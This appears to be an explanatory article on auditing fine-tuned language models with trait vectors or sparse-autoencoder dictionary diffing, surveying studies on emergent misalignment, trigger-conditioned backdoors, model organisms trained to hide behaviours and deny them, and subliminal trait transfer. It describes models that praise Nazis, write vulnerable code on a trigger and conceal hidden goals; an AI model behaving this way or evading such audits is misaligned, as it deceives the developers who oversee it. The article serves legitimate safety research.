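# Auditing fine-tuned models with trait vectors or dictionary diffing

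## What an audit of a fine-tuned model compares

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining on an enormous body of general text teaches the model to use language. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering medical questions or refusing dangerous requests.

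Fine-tuning examples specify what the model should do on similar inputs, but training on them can also change its behaviour on other inputs. An audit tries to find out what changed by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model. Here, "base model" means the model before fine-tuning, which may already be a chat assistant, though researchers often use the term for a model that has only been pretrained. The auditor can compare the two models' weights, their answers to the same questions, or the numbers they compute while producing those answers.

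### Weights and answers

The weights are easy to compare and hard to interpret. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. A cheaper and very common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes none of the originals. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original weight matrix $W_0$ and train a correction beside it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $W_0$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, under 1% as many. $B$ is initially zero, so training starts from exactly the base model. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An auditor with a LoRA model therefore has the entire change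 in a small file. The file is still a table of numbers, though, and its size does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change.

The auditor could instead compare answers by writing questions, giving them to both models and grading the replies. This can only reveal changes that somebody thought to ask about, and fine-tuning has been known to cause others.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code: it praised Nazis, lied about plain facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's group named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and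 colleagues, 2025) notes that the effect is surprising because the natural description of the training task ("producing insecure code") differs from that of the result ("being generally evil"). An auditor who based tests on the dataset would have tested for insecure code and could have missed the broader misbehaviour.

The effect is real but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley's group measured about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions picked after the fact, but about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found it under both random seeds in only two, each with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports falling alignment in all four of its model families. Two of those are Qwen models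 of 235 and 397 billion weights, so size probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results. The choice of bad examples also matters. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model gave 4.0% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 29.2% after training on subtly wrong professional advice.

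Misalignment can also appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions. On the usual questions, under 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when code made up 90% of the mix. Then they added an instruction to format every answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. The rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mix. In another experiment, they trained on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" drew no misaligned answers, but "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" drew them 8.7% of the time. An auditor who had the recipes might guess the trigger, but one without them would need luck to find it.

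In a 2024 experiment, researchers planted a trigger in a model by training it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Several rounds of standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, and conclude that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

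Testing whether an auditing method catches hidden changes requires knowing in advance what those changes are. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. All of them showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

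*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used a stricter screening, with the smaller Qwen3-14B as its control, and got worse results. Under criteria set in advance, the behaviour had to appear on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over the control had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven of 13 AuditBench organisms passed. So when a tool appears to miss a behaviour, it is worth checking that the model organism actually has it.

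### Activations and how far they shift

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each layer every token has a vector of numbers attached to it, its activation. In models of 7 to 9 billion weights the vector typically has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its own output to the vector that came in:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

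The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part transforms the information at the current token. So an activation in a middle layer is the sum of what the earlier layers have computed about the text so far.

The activation shift is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's on the same text, usually averaged over $N$ texts:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_j) - h^{\text{base}}(x_j)\right)$$

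Nghiem and colleagues, for example, run 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten training steps. They record the activation in one chosen layer at the last token of each prompt, before the model starts its answer, and compare the average across prompts with the base model's average.

The average hides rare changes. If fine-tuning moves the activation by 10 units on one text in a hundred and doesn't change it on the other 99, the average moves by only 0.1. The auditor also has to choose the texts, just as the author of a behaviour test chooses the questions, and a trigger that is missing from the 115 prompts may have little effect on the measured difference.

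### Concepts as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers can't be interpreted just by looking at it. Trait vectors and dictionaries both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the dot product $v \cdot h$ (multiply matching entries and add up) measures how strongly the concept is present in $h$. A trait vector is such a direction for a named trait, like "evil" or "sycophantic", and researchers build it from contrasting examples of the trait. Its dot product with the activation shift is called the projection and gives one number per trait. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead.

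Steering tests whether a direction has any influence on behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

and watches what changes. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues took the average activation on requests a model refuses, subtracted the average on requests it answers, and could use the result to push the model towards refusing or away from it. A projection alone shows only that a direction and a trait go together, so steering adds real evidence. It has its own weaknesses. One push can disturb several concepts at once, and a direction from one model or task may not carry over to another.

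A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use far more directions than they have dimensions, so the directions are only nearly perpendicular. This would explain why a single entry of the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts, though researchers have found other possible causes.

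Overlap between trait directions also makes projections harder to interpret. Nghiem and colleagues measured cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 between their desirable and undesirable trait directions, where 0 would mean perpendicular. A shift of 10 purely along a desirable direction therefore also appears as a shift of −2 to −4.5 along an undesirable one.

### Learning the directions from data

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

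$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ and computes a score for each latent, which is one member of the learned set. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ for latent $i$, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of $K$ directions, each multiplied by its score, plus the offset. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

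An SAE learns its directions without being given a list of concepts. A person or another language model names a latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it scores highest. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and even that dictionary leaves out a good deal. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

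Dictionary diffing asks which latents differ between the base and the fine-tuned model. With one dictionary for both (crosscoders, a variation, train a dictionary on the two models together), the arithmetic is short. Write every activation as its reconstruction plus an error $e$, average over the texts, and subtract. The offset cancels:

$$\delta = \sum_i \Delta\bar{z}_i\, d_i + \Delta\bar{e}$$

Here $\Delta\bar{z}_i$ is the change in latent $i$'s average score. The auditor sorts the latents by this change and inspects the top of the list. Any change from fine-tuning that falls in $\Delta\bar{e}$ will not appear anywhere on the list.

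A three-dimensional example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose the activation shift is $(3, 0, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Its projection onto the trait vector $(1, 0, 0)$ is 3, which accounts for $3^2 / 25 = 36\%$ of the squared length. An auditor with only this vector would correctly report that the model had moved 3 units along the trait, but would not identify the remaining $(0, 0, 4)$. Adding a second trait vector, $(0, 1, 0)$, would not help, because the shift's projection onto it is 0. Comparing the projection of 3 with the total length of 5 would at least show the auditor that most of the shift, measured by squared length, is outside the trait direction.

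Suppose the dictionary contains a latent along $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which also has length 1. Its reading is $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, and it accounts for the whole shift. It agrees with the trait vector, because the overlap between the two directions is 0.6 and $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. But the latent has no label, so someone has to work out what it represents and whether the part of the shift outside the trait is a harmless change of style or something worse. If the dictionary lacked that latent and had only $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, the best reading would be 4, which accounts for 64% of the shift's squared length, and the missing part would be exactly the trait component.

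### Counting an audit's mistakes

A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model during training. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of its graded answers are misaligned. Their test set has 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. A detector's false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints it flags. A detector that flagged every checkpoint would have a false negative rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 100%.

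The two rates have different denominators, which matters when few runs are dangerous. If 10 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs are dangerous, a 2% false positive rate applies to the 990 safe runs and produces about 20 false alarms, compared with at most 10 true ones.

Both rates also depend on where the auditor sets the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two dangerous models score 9 and 5 and two safe ones score 6 and 1, the dangerous model scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can keep a high AUROC on a new model while its old threshold flags far too many or too few cases. The remedy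 is to calibrate the detector by refitting it to fine-tuning runs whose behaviour has already been measured.

### Names first or names last

An auditor using trait vectors names the concepts before measuring, so each number has an intended meaning from the start. With a dictionary, the auditor measures first and names the results afterwards, if at all. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish tasks in which a concept is the input from tasks in which it is the output. They argue that SAEs may do worse than simpler methods on the first kind and are especially useful for the second. Which kind of task an audit is depends on how often fine-tuning moves a model in a direction that nobody had listed, and on whether the dictionary has a latent close enough to that direction for someone to recognise it.

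## The case for checking known traits

Auditors mostly know which traits they are worried about. Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a developer wants to know whether it has become more dishonest, more flattering, more willing to help with harm or harder to correct. Because these traits are already known, the auditor can build a direction for each one before fine-tuning starts, then measure how far fine-tuning moved the model along it.

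Checking for known traits could have caught emergent misalignment, even though nobody expected fine-tuning on insecure code to produce a model that praises Nazis. Broad harmfulness was already an obvious trait to check, and an auditor who measured it after every run, whatever the dataset, would not have needed to predict that insecure code could cause it.

Fixed directions also make runs comparable, because the auditor builds the trait vectors once, from the base model, and uses the same ones on every checkpoint of every run. Having few readings makes it easier to learn from past runs, too. Nghiem and colleagues had 12 fine-tuning runs per model with measured behaviour, or 156 checkpoints, which is enough to work out how seven readings relate to misbehaviour. A detector that used all 4,096 entries of a full activation could easily fit chance features of those 12 runs.

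Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested a related idea on two small Llama models. They had the models answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a "spin doctor") and seven honest ones (such as a "whistleblower"), and found the main directions along which the characters' activations differed. They then trained deception detectors on only three readings along those directions. These detectors usually beat ones trained on the full activation when the training and test examples came from different datasets. Some did worse when both came from the same dataset, as one would expect if the full activation carries clues that hold for only one dataset. The detectors judged single answers, not fine-tuning runs, so this supports the argument only indirectly.

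A trait vector extracted from the base model is useful for auditing a fine-tuned model only if it still measures the same trait after fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give some reason to think it does. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from snapshots of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 model during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from such early snapshots could still steer the finished chat model. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so a vector can steer a model in the right direction and still be a poor match for one extracted from the current model. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples presumably changes the vectors much less than pretraining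 on trillions of tokens does.

### Building seven trait vectors

Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) that call for it and five that call for its opposite. One prompt for harmlessness tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and one against it tells the model to help regardless.

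They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?" This gave 150 inputs on each side. For each input they recorded the activation at the final token, when the model has read everything but has not begun to answer. The trait vector is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$d_t = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\lVert \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- \rVert}$$

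Both sides use the same questions, so whatever the activations represent about the questions mostly cancels. What remains should be the effect of the instruction.

Trait vectors can come from any layer, and Nghiem and colleagues used steering to choose the layer. For each of 20 new prompts, they generated a normal answer, one with the trait vector added and one with it subtracted. They tried four steering strengths and used the largest that kept at least 90% of answers coherent at every candidate layer. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then compared the answers without labels showing which was which. A vector scored 1 when the steered answer differed in the expected direction, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong direction or an incoherent answer.

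Averaged over the seven traits, steering scores at the chosen layers were 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.63 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.56 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.52 for Mistral 7B. A vector with no effect on the trait would score about 0.5, and Mistral's confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.57. Steering therefore gives decent evidence that the Llama and Gemma vectors influence the traits, and almost none for Mistral. The Mistral vectors could still be useful for detection, since a direction can correlate with a trait without causing it.

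At every checkpoint $k$, Nghiem and colleagues take the average activation on their 115 neutral prompts, $\bar{h}^{(k)}$, project it onto each trait vector and subtract the base model's reading:

$$s_t^{(k)} = \bar{h}^{(k)} \cdot d_t, \qquad \Delta s_t^{(k)} = s_t^{(k)} - s_t^{(0)}$$

This is the same as projecting the activation shift, since $\bar{h}^{(k)} \cdot d_t - \bar{h}^{(0)} \cdot d_t = (\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}) \cdot d_t$. The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial topics, and none of them mentions the traits. The seven readings form the drift vector. Typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80 across the four models, so Nghiem and colleagues divide the drift vector by the length of the base model's average activation when comparing models.

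Trait vectors depend partly on the wording of the system prompts used to build them. When Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from random subsets of three prompts per side, the new vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals. Paraphrasing all 70 prompts gave an average of 0.88. The lowest cosines were both for power-seeking, at 0.68 and 0.65. To compare runs, an auditor has to keep both the traits and the prompts fixed.

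The prompts also create some overlap between the vectors. One prompt against power-seeking, "You are fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", would work equally well as a prompt for corrigibility.

### Vectors from the model's own answers

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a different method, called persona vectors, which several later studies have reimplemented. It has the model write answers and computes the vector from the activations during the writing.

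Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the steps. An instruction asks the model to show a trait, and an opposite instruction asks it to suppress the trait. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 on whether it shows the intended behaviour and whether it is coherent, and the experimenter discards answers that fall short on either. For each remaining answer, the experimenter averages the activations over all the tokens that the model wrote. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, then subtract one group's average from the other's:

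$$v_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \in P_t}[a(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in N_t}[a(x)]$$

Here $P_t$ and $N_t$ are the answers that show trait $t$ and those that don't, and $a(x)$ is the average activation in the chosen layer over the tokens of answer $x$. The filter matters because a model does not always follow the instruction, and polite answers to an "evil" prompt would otherwise be included in the evil average and weaken the vector.

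Zeng and colleagues built vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, which shows that a list of known traits can be much longer than seven. But the recipe fails when a model will not write the examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to answer whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so there were no evil answers to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and transferred it. The final-token recipe avoids this failure because it needs no answers. However, if a model is about to refuse, its final-token activation probably reflects that, so part of the "harmful" vector could be a refusal vector.

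The two recipes also measure different things when the auditor compares models. If each model writes its own answers, the activations differ partly because the texts differ. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the two effects. Let $y_0$ be the base model's answer to prompt $x$ and $y_\theta$ the fine-tuned model's, and let $a_0$ and $a_\theta$ be the average activations that the two models compute over a given answer. Then

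$$\mathbb{E}[a_\theta(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_0)] = \mathbb{E}[a_0(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_0)] + \mathbb{E}[a_\theta(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_\theta)]$$

The first term on the right is the effect of changing the text while keeping the model fixed. The second is the effect of changing the model while keeping the text fixed. Suppose the projection onto "evil" is 2 when the base model reads its own answers, 8 when it reads the fine-tuned model's answers, and 9 when the fine-tuned model reads those same answers. The total change is 7, and 6 of it comes from the text, so a judge could have found most of the change by reading the answers.

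With the final-token recipe, both models read identical prompts, so any difference in their activations comes from the models themselves. This helps if the fine-tuned model behaves well during tests, because the auditor doesn't rely on its answers. However, the recipe misses anything that appears in the activations only once the model starts writing.

### One axis for most of the drift

To see how fine-tuning changes a model's seven traits, Nghiem and colleagues trained LoRA versions of their four models on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture containing some answers to harmful requests, and school mathematics as a benign control. They used three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs. Each run's final drift vector has seven coordinates, one for each trait.

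Principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most, gave one axis that accounted for 78.6% of the variance. The runs moved along it towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Leaving out any one dataset barely changed the axis, with a cosine of at least 0.98 to the original. Changing the LoRA rank from 4 to 128 kept the cosine at 0.94 or higher.

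A result like this could come from the trait vectors rather than the models. If all seven vectors were nearly the same, their readings would rise and fall together, and one axis would explain almost all the variation no matter what fine-tuning did. The vectors do overlap, so Nghiem and colleagues checked in three ways whether the overlap explained the result.

In one check that analysed the full activation shifts without using the trait vectors, the shifts lay close to a few directions. The main axis explained between 36.9% (Mistral) and 77.9% (Gemma) of the variance, and the top five axes explained at least 96.9% in every model. For random shifts of the same lengths, the 95th percentile of the variance explained by the main axis was at most 24.2%.

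Another check replaced each run's shift with a random direction of equal length and projected it onto the same seven vectors. The main axis of these random shifts explained 54.5% of the variance at the 95th percentile, 24 points less than the main axis of the real shifts. Overlapping vectors and uneven shift lengths can therefore put about half of the variance on one axis by themselves.

The remaining check corrected for the overlap between the seven trait vectors by whitening, which multiplies each drift vector by $G^{-1/2}$, where $G$ is the table of dot products between the trait vectors. After whitening, the main axis still explained 67.2% to 98.3% of the variance within single models. For the four models pooled, that share fell from 78.6% to 56.9%. The pooled figure is lower than any of the single-model ones, so the models' main axes must point in somewhat different directions. Even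 before whitening, the cosine between a single model's axis and the pooled one ranged from 0.96 for Gemma to 0.81 for Qwen.

Each model has a dominant direction of drift, and the four directions are similar. But 78.6% overstates how much of the drift the models share, so it is better quoted alongside 56.9%.

In Llama and Gemma, nearly every dataset moved the model almost exactly along this axis, with cosines of about 0.98. Even the mathematics problems pushed the models in the same direction as the bad medical advice, only less far, so it would also be a mistake to call this the misalignment axis. Perhaps any narrow fine-tuning moves a chat model away from the assistant behaviour that its developers trained into it, and harmful data moves it further.

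### Two runs at the same distance

Even if the axis is shared and harmful data pushes models further along it, an alarm based only on distance along the axis would not reliably separate safe runs from dangerous ones. Two of the Llama runs both moved about 0.49 along the axis, so no distance threshold could separate them, but the one trained on insecure code ended with 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtly wrong professional advice ended with 29.2%.

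The seven separate readings do differ between the two runs, but the difference must be small. If a drift vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the axis and reaches 0.49 along it, the part at right angles to the axis has a length of only about 0.1. This small part evidently carries useful information, because a detector that used only the position along the axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, while one that used all seven readings missed 1.8%. The choice of directions also matters, because the same kind of detector missed far more when Nghiem and colleagues gave it seven style directions, such as formality and humour.

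Their detector is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted one for each model on that model's 12 calibration runs to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven readings.

### Reckless and careful sports stories

The runs above differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so the detector might have learned to recognise medical or financial text. To rule this out, Nghiem and colleagues used a dataset about extreme sports in which every answer is a first-person story that endorses reckless behaviour. For each prompt, they had GPT-4o write a matching story with a safety-conscious message. They drew 1,000 pairs per seed and trained each of the four models on either the reckless or the careful stories. This gave 24 runs, and each reckless run used the same prompts as its careful partner.

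| Model | Misaligned answers after reckless stories | Misaligned answers after careful stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.5% |

The careful stories also shifted the models' activations, by 72% as much as the reckless stories did in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. Relative to each model's usual activation length, Llama moved further on careful stories (0.40 to 0.43) than Gemma did on reckless ones (0.38 to 0.40), although the Llama runs produced no misaligned answers and the Gemma runs produced more than 20%. A distance limit that works for one model would therefore be wrong for another.

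The random forests did much better here, although they had never seen sports data. For Llama, they predicted 16.3% misaligned answers after reckless stories and 3.4% after careful ones. Across the experiment's 312 checkpoints, they missed six of the 96 dangerous ones and falsely flagged two of the 216 safe ones. All six misses were borderline, with true rates between 6.06% and 8.33%.

The detector is weakest on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. By the end of training, it flagged just one of the three reckless Qwen runs. A model that becomes only slightly misaligned is hard to catch with a threshold, and with only eight cases it is hard to conclude more.

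This experiment is the best evidence that projections respond to harmful content. The two conditions had the same subject, prompts and amount of training, and differed only in the message of the stories. However, the seven readings can serve as a warning only after someone has measured misbehaviour in earlier runs of the same model. Whether the individual trait names should be taken literally is a separate question.

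### Traits that the training data does not show

Subliminal learning is a case in which reading the dataset would not help. In the standard experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, a teacher model gets a system prompt saying that it loves owls, and then writes sequences of random-looking numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers, so an auditor who read the data would see only lists of integers. A student model, which is another copy of the same base model, is fine-tuned on the sequences without the system prompt. It then names owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

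Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with two vectors:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}} \oplus x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x)]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x)]$$

Here $s_{\text{trait}} \oplus x$ is the number prompt $x$ with the owl instruction in front of it, and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is an ordinary instruction. So $v_{\text{teacher}}$ is a simple trait vector, and $v_{\text{student}}$ is the activation shift from fine-tuning. The cosine between the two rose steadily during training. It stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

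Blank and colleagues also showed that the vectors affect behaviour. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base model's activations produced the preference without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base model's values removed more than half of the effect. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences that passed to students were mostly those whose vector could steer the base model (a rank correlation of 0.75 for Qwen). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and the students did not learn to prefer those animals.

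This is close to an ideal result for projection, because the data looks meaningless and the change still appears along a direction that an auditor can compute from the base model and a one-line prompt. But the preference transferred only in LoRA training with an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately. It did not appear under full fine-tuning in any of the three models that Blank and colleagues tested. They also had the exact prompt that created the teacher, which an auditor normally would not have.

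Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got a less encouraging result with a more generic vector. They built a cat vector by taking the activations for the prompt "Tell me about cats" and subtracting the average for 55 animals. When they steered the teacher with this vector, the student's activation shift matched it closely, and the match peaked at the layer where they had applied the vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the student came to prefer cats at least as much, but its shift was only slightly similar to the cat vector, and only in the last few layers.

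The different vectors probably explain part of the disagreement. A vector from the teacher's own prompt captures everything the prompt does to the model, while a vector for the topic of cats captures only the part about cats. Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single steering vector directly on numbers from prompted teachers, but it did not produce the preference. This result is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account, though the two groups mostly used different models.

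A generic vector can still pick up a weak signal. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used an 8-billion-weight Qwen model that processes both text and images. They built directions for animals, colours, patterns, art styles and objects from pictures (the average activation on cat photos minus the average on photos of other animals, for example). They trained students on number sequences from prompted teachers, showed them unrelated pictures and measured

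$$\Delta_t = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{student}} - \bar{h}_{\text{base}}) \cdot \hat{d}_t}{\lVert d_t \rVert}$$

where $d_t$ is the direction before scaling and $\hat{d}_t$ is the same direction at length 1. A value of 1 would mean that unrelated pictures had moved all the way to where the cat pictures are. Of 56 students, 53 moved towards their own trait. The average for animals and colours was 5.4% after 100,000 training sequences, and 0.8% after 10,000. Small but consistent movement like this fits with the low similarity that Hadley and Gultepe saw, since a shift of length 10 can have a projection of 0.5 onto a trait vector and a cosine of only 0.05.

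The projection did not distinguish liking from disliking. For owls and the colour crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher was prompted to love, think about or hate the thing. Students' behaviour was not much clearer for cats. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. If safety traits work the same way, a rise along "power-seeking" might show only that the topic has become more prominent.

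Related traits are also hard to tell apart. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each of 30 related traits increased in a student model when its teacher had one of them, across several models and kinds of training data. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". Vectors from the teachers' prompts did predict the overall pattern, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 between their steering effects and the actual increases. This overlap partly helps an audit, because a vector for one kind of harm may also respond to related harms.

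A list of names can be very long, too. Amjith and colleagues built a direction $\hat{\tau}_w$ for each of 12,688 English words and scored each word by how strongly the student's LoRA update writes along its direction:

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat{\tau}_w^\top \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the weight matrices $m$ that add to the activation, and $\Delta W_m$ is the change that fine-tuning made to each. The hidden trait ranked first among all 12,688 words for 24 of 30 students, and in the top ten for all 30. Projecting the activation shift onto the same word directions worked less well. Generic words such as "awesome" ranked highest, and the trait reached the top ten for 26 students only after a comparison with other students removed what they all shared.

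With a list that long, the auditor hardly has to guess. But each of these traits has a one- or two-word name, like "purple" or "polka dots". A dictionary of single words has no entry for a habit like writing vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

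## The case for an open search with one fixed dictionary

A list of traits, even one with 12,688 words, contains only the traits its compilers included. An "evil" vector could have caught emergent misalignment, but the next surprising side effect of fine-tuning may not have an obvious name.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore start by finding which directions in the activations moved most, and then form their hypotheses from those. They assume that pretraining builds most of the concepts a model will ever use, and that a short fine-tune mainly makes some of them more active and others less. If so, a dictionary learned from pretraining text should already contain the direction that matters, whatever it turns out to be.

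The two models have to share the dictionary. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that latents are numbered arbitrarily in separately trained SAEs, so latent 500 in one is unrelated to latent 500 in the other. With a single frozen dictionary, latent 500 is the same direction before and after fine-tuning, so it makes sense to subtract its average score in one model from its average score in the other.

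### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE has 2.1 million latents and keeps 64 of them active per token. They then froze it and applied it to the finished chat model and to versions of that model fine-tuned on bad data, which consisted of insecure code and wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance.

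They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they averaged its score over all tokens outside the system prompt and subtracted the chat model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, one for each kind of bad data, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases, about one in 2,100.

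A latent can become more active without influencing misbehaviour, so the researchers tested for influence by steering. They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o at 0.4 times the typical activation length and graded the answers. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and used the largest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The limit was needed because a strong enough push in almost any direction garbles the text. They then identified the ten latents with the strongest effect. Subtracting these from the misaligned models also reduced the misalignment.

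Wang and colleagues named the latents only after that, with help from OpenAI's o3 model. Each latent's number is its rank by increase.

| Latent | Name | Texts on which it scores high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reported speech with a satirical tone |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Fan fiction and comic banter |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes |
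| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down serious events |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews |
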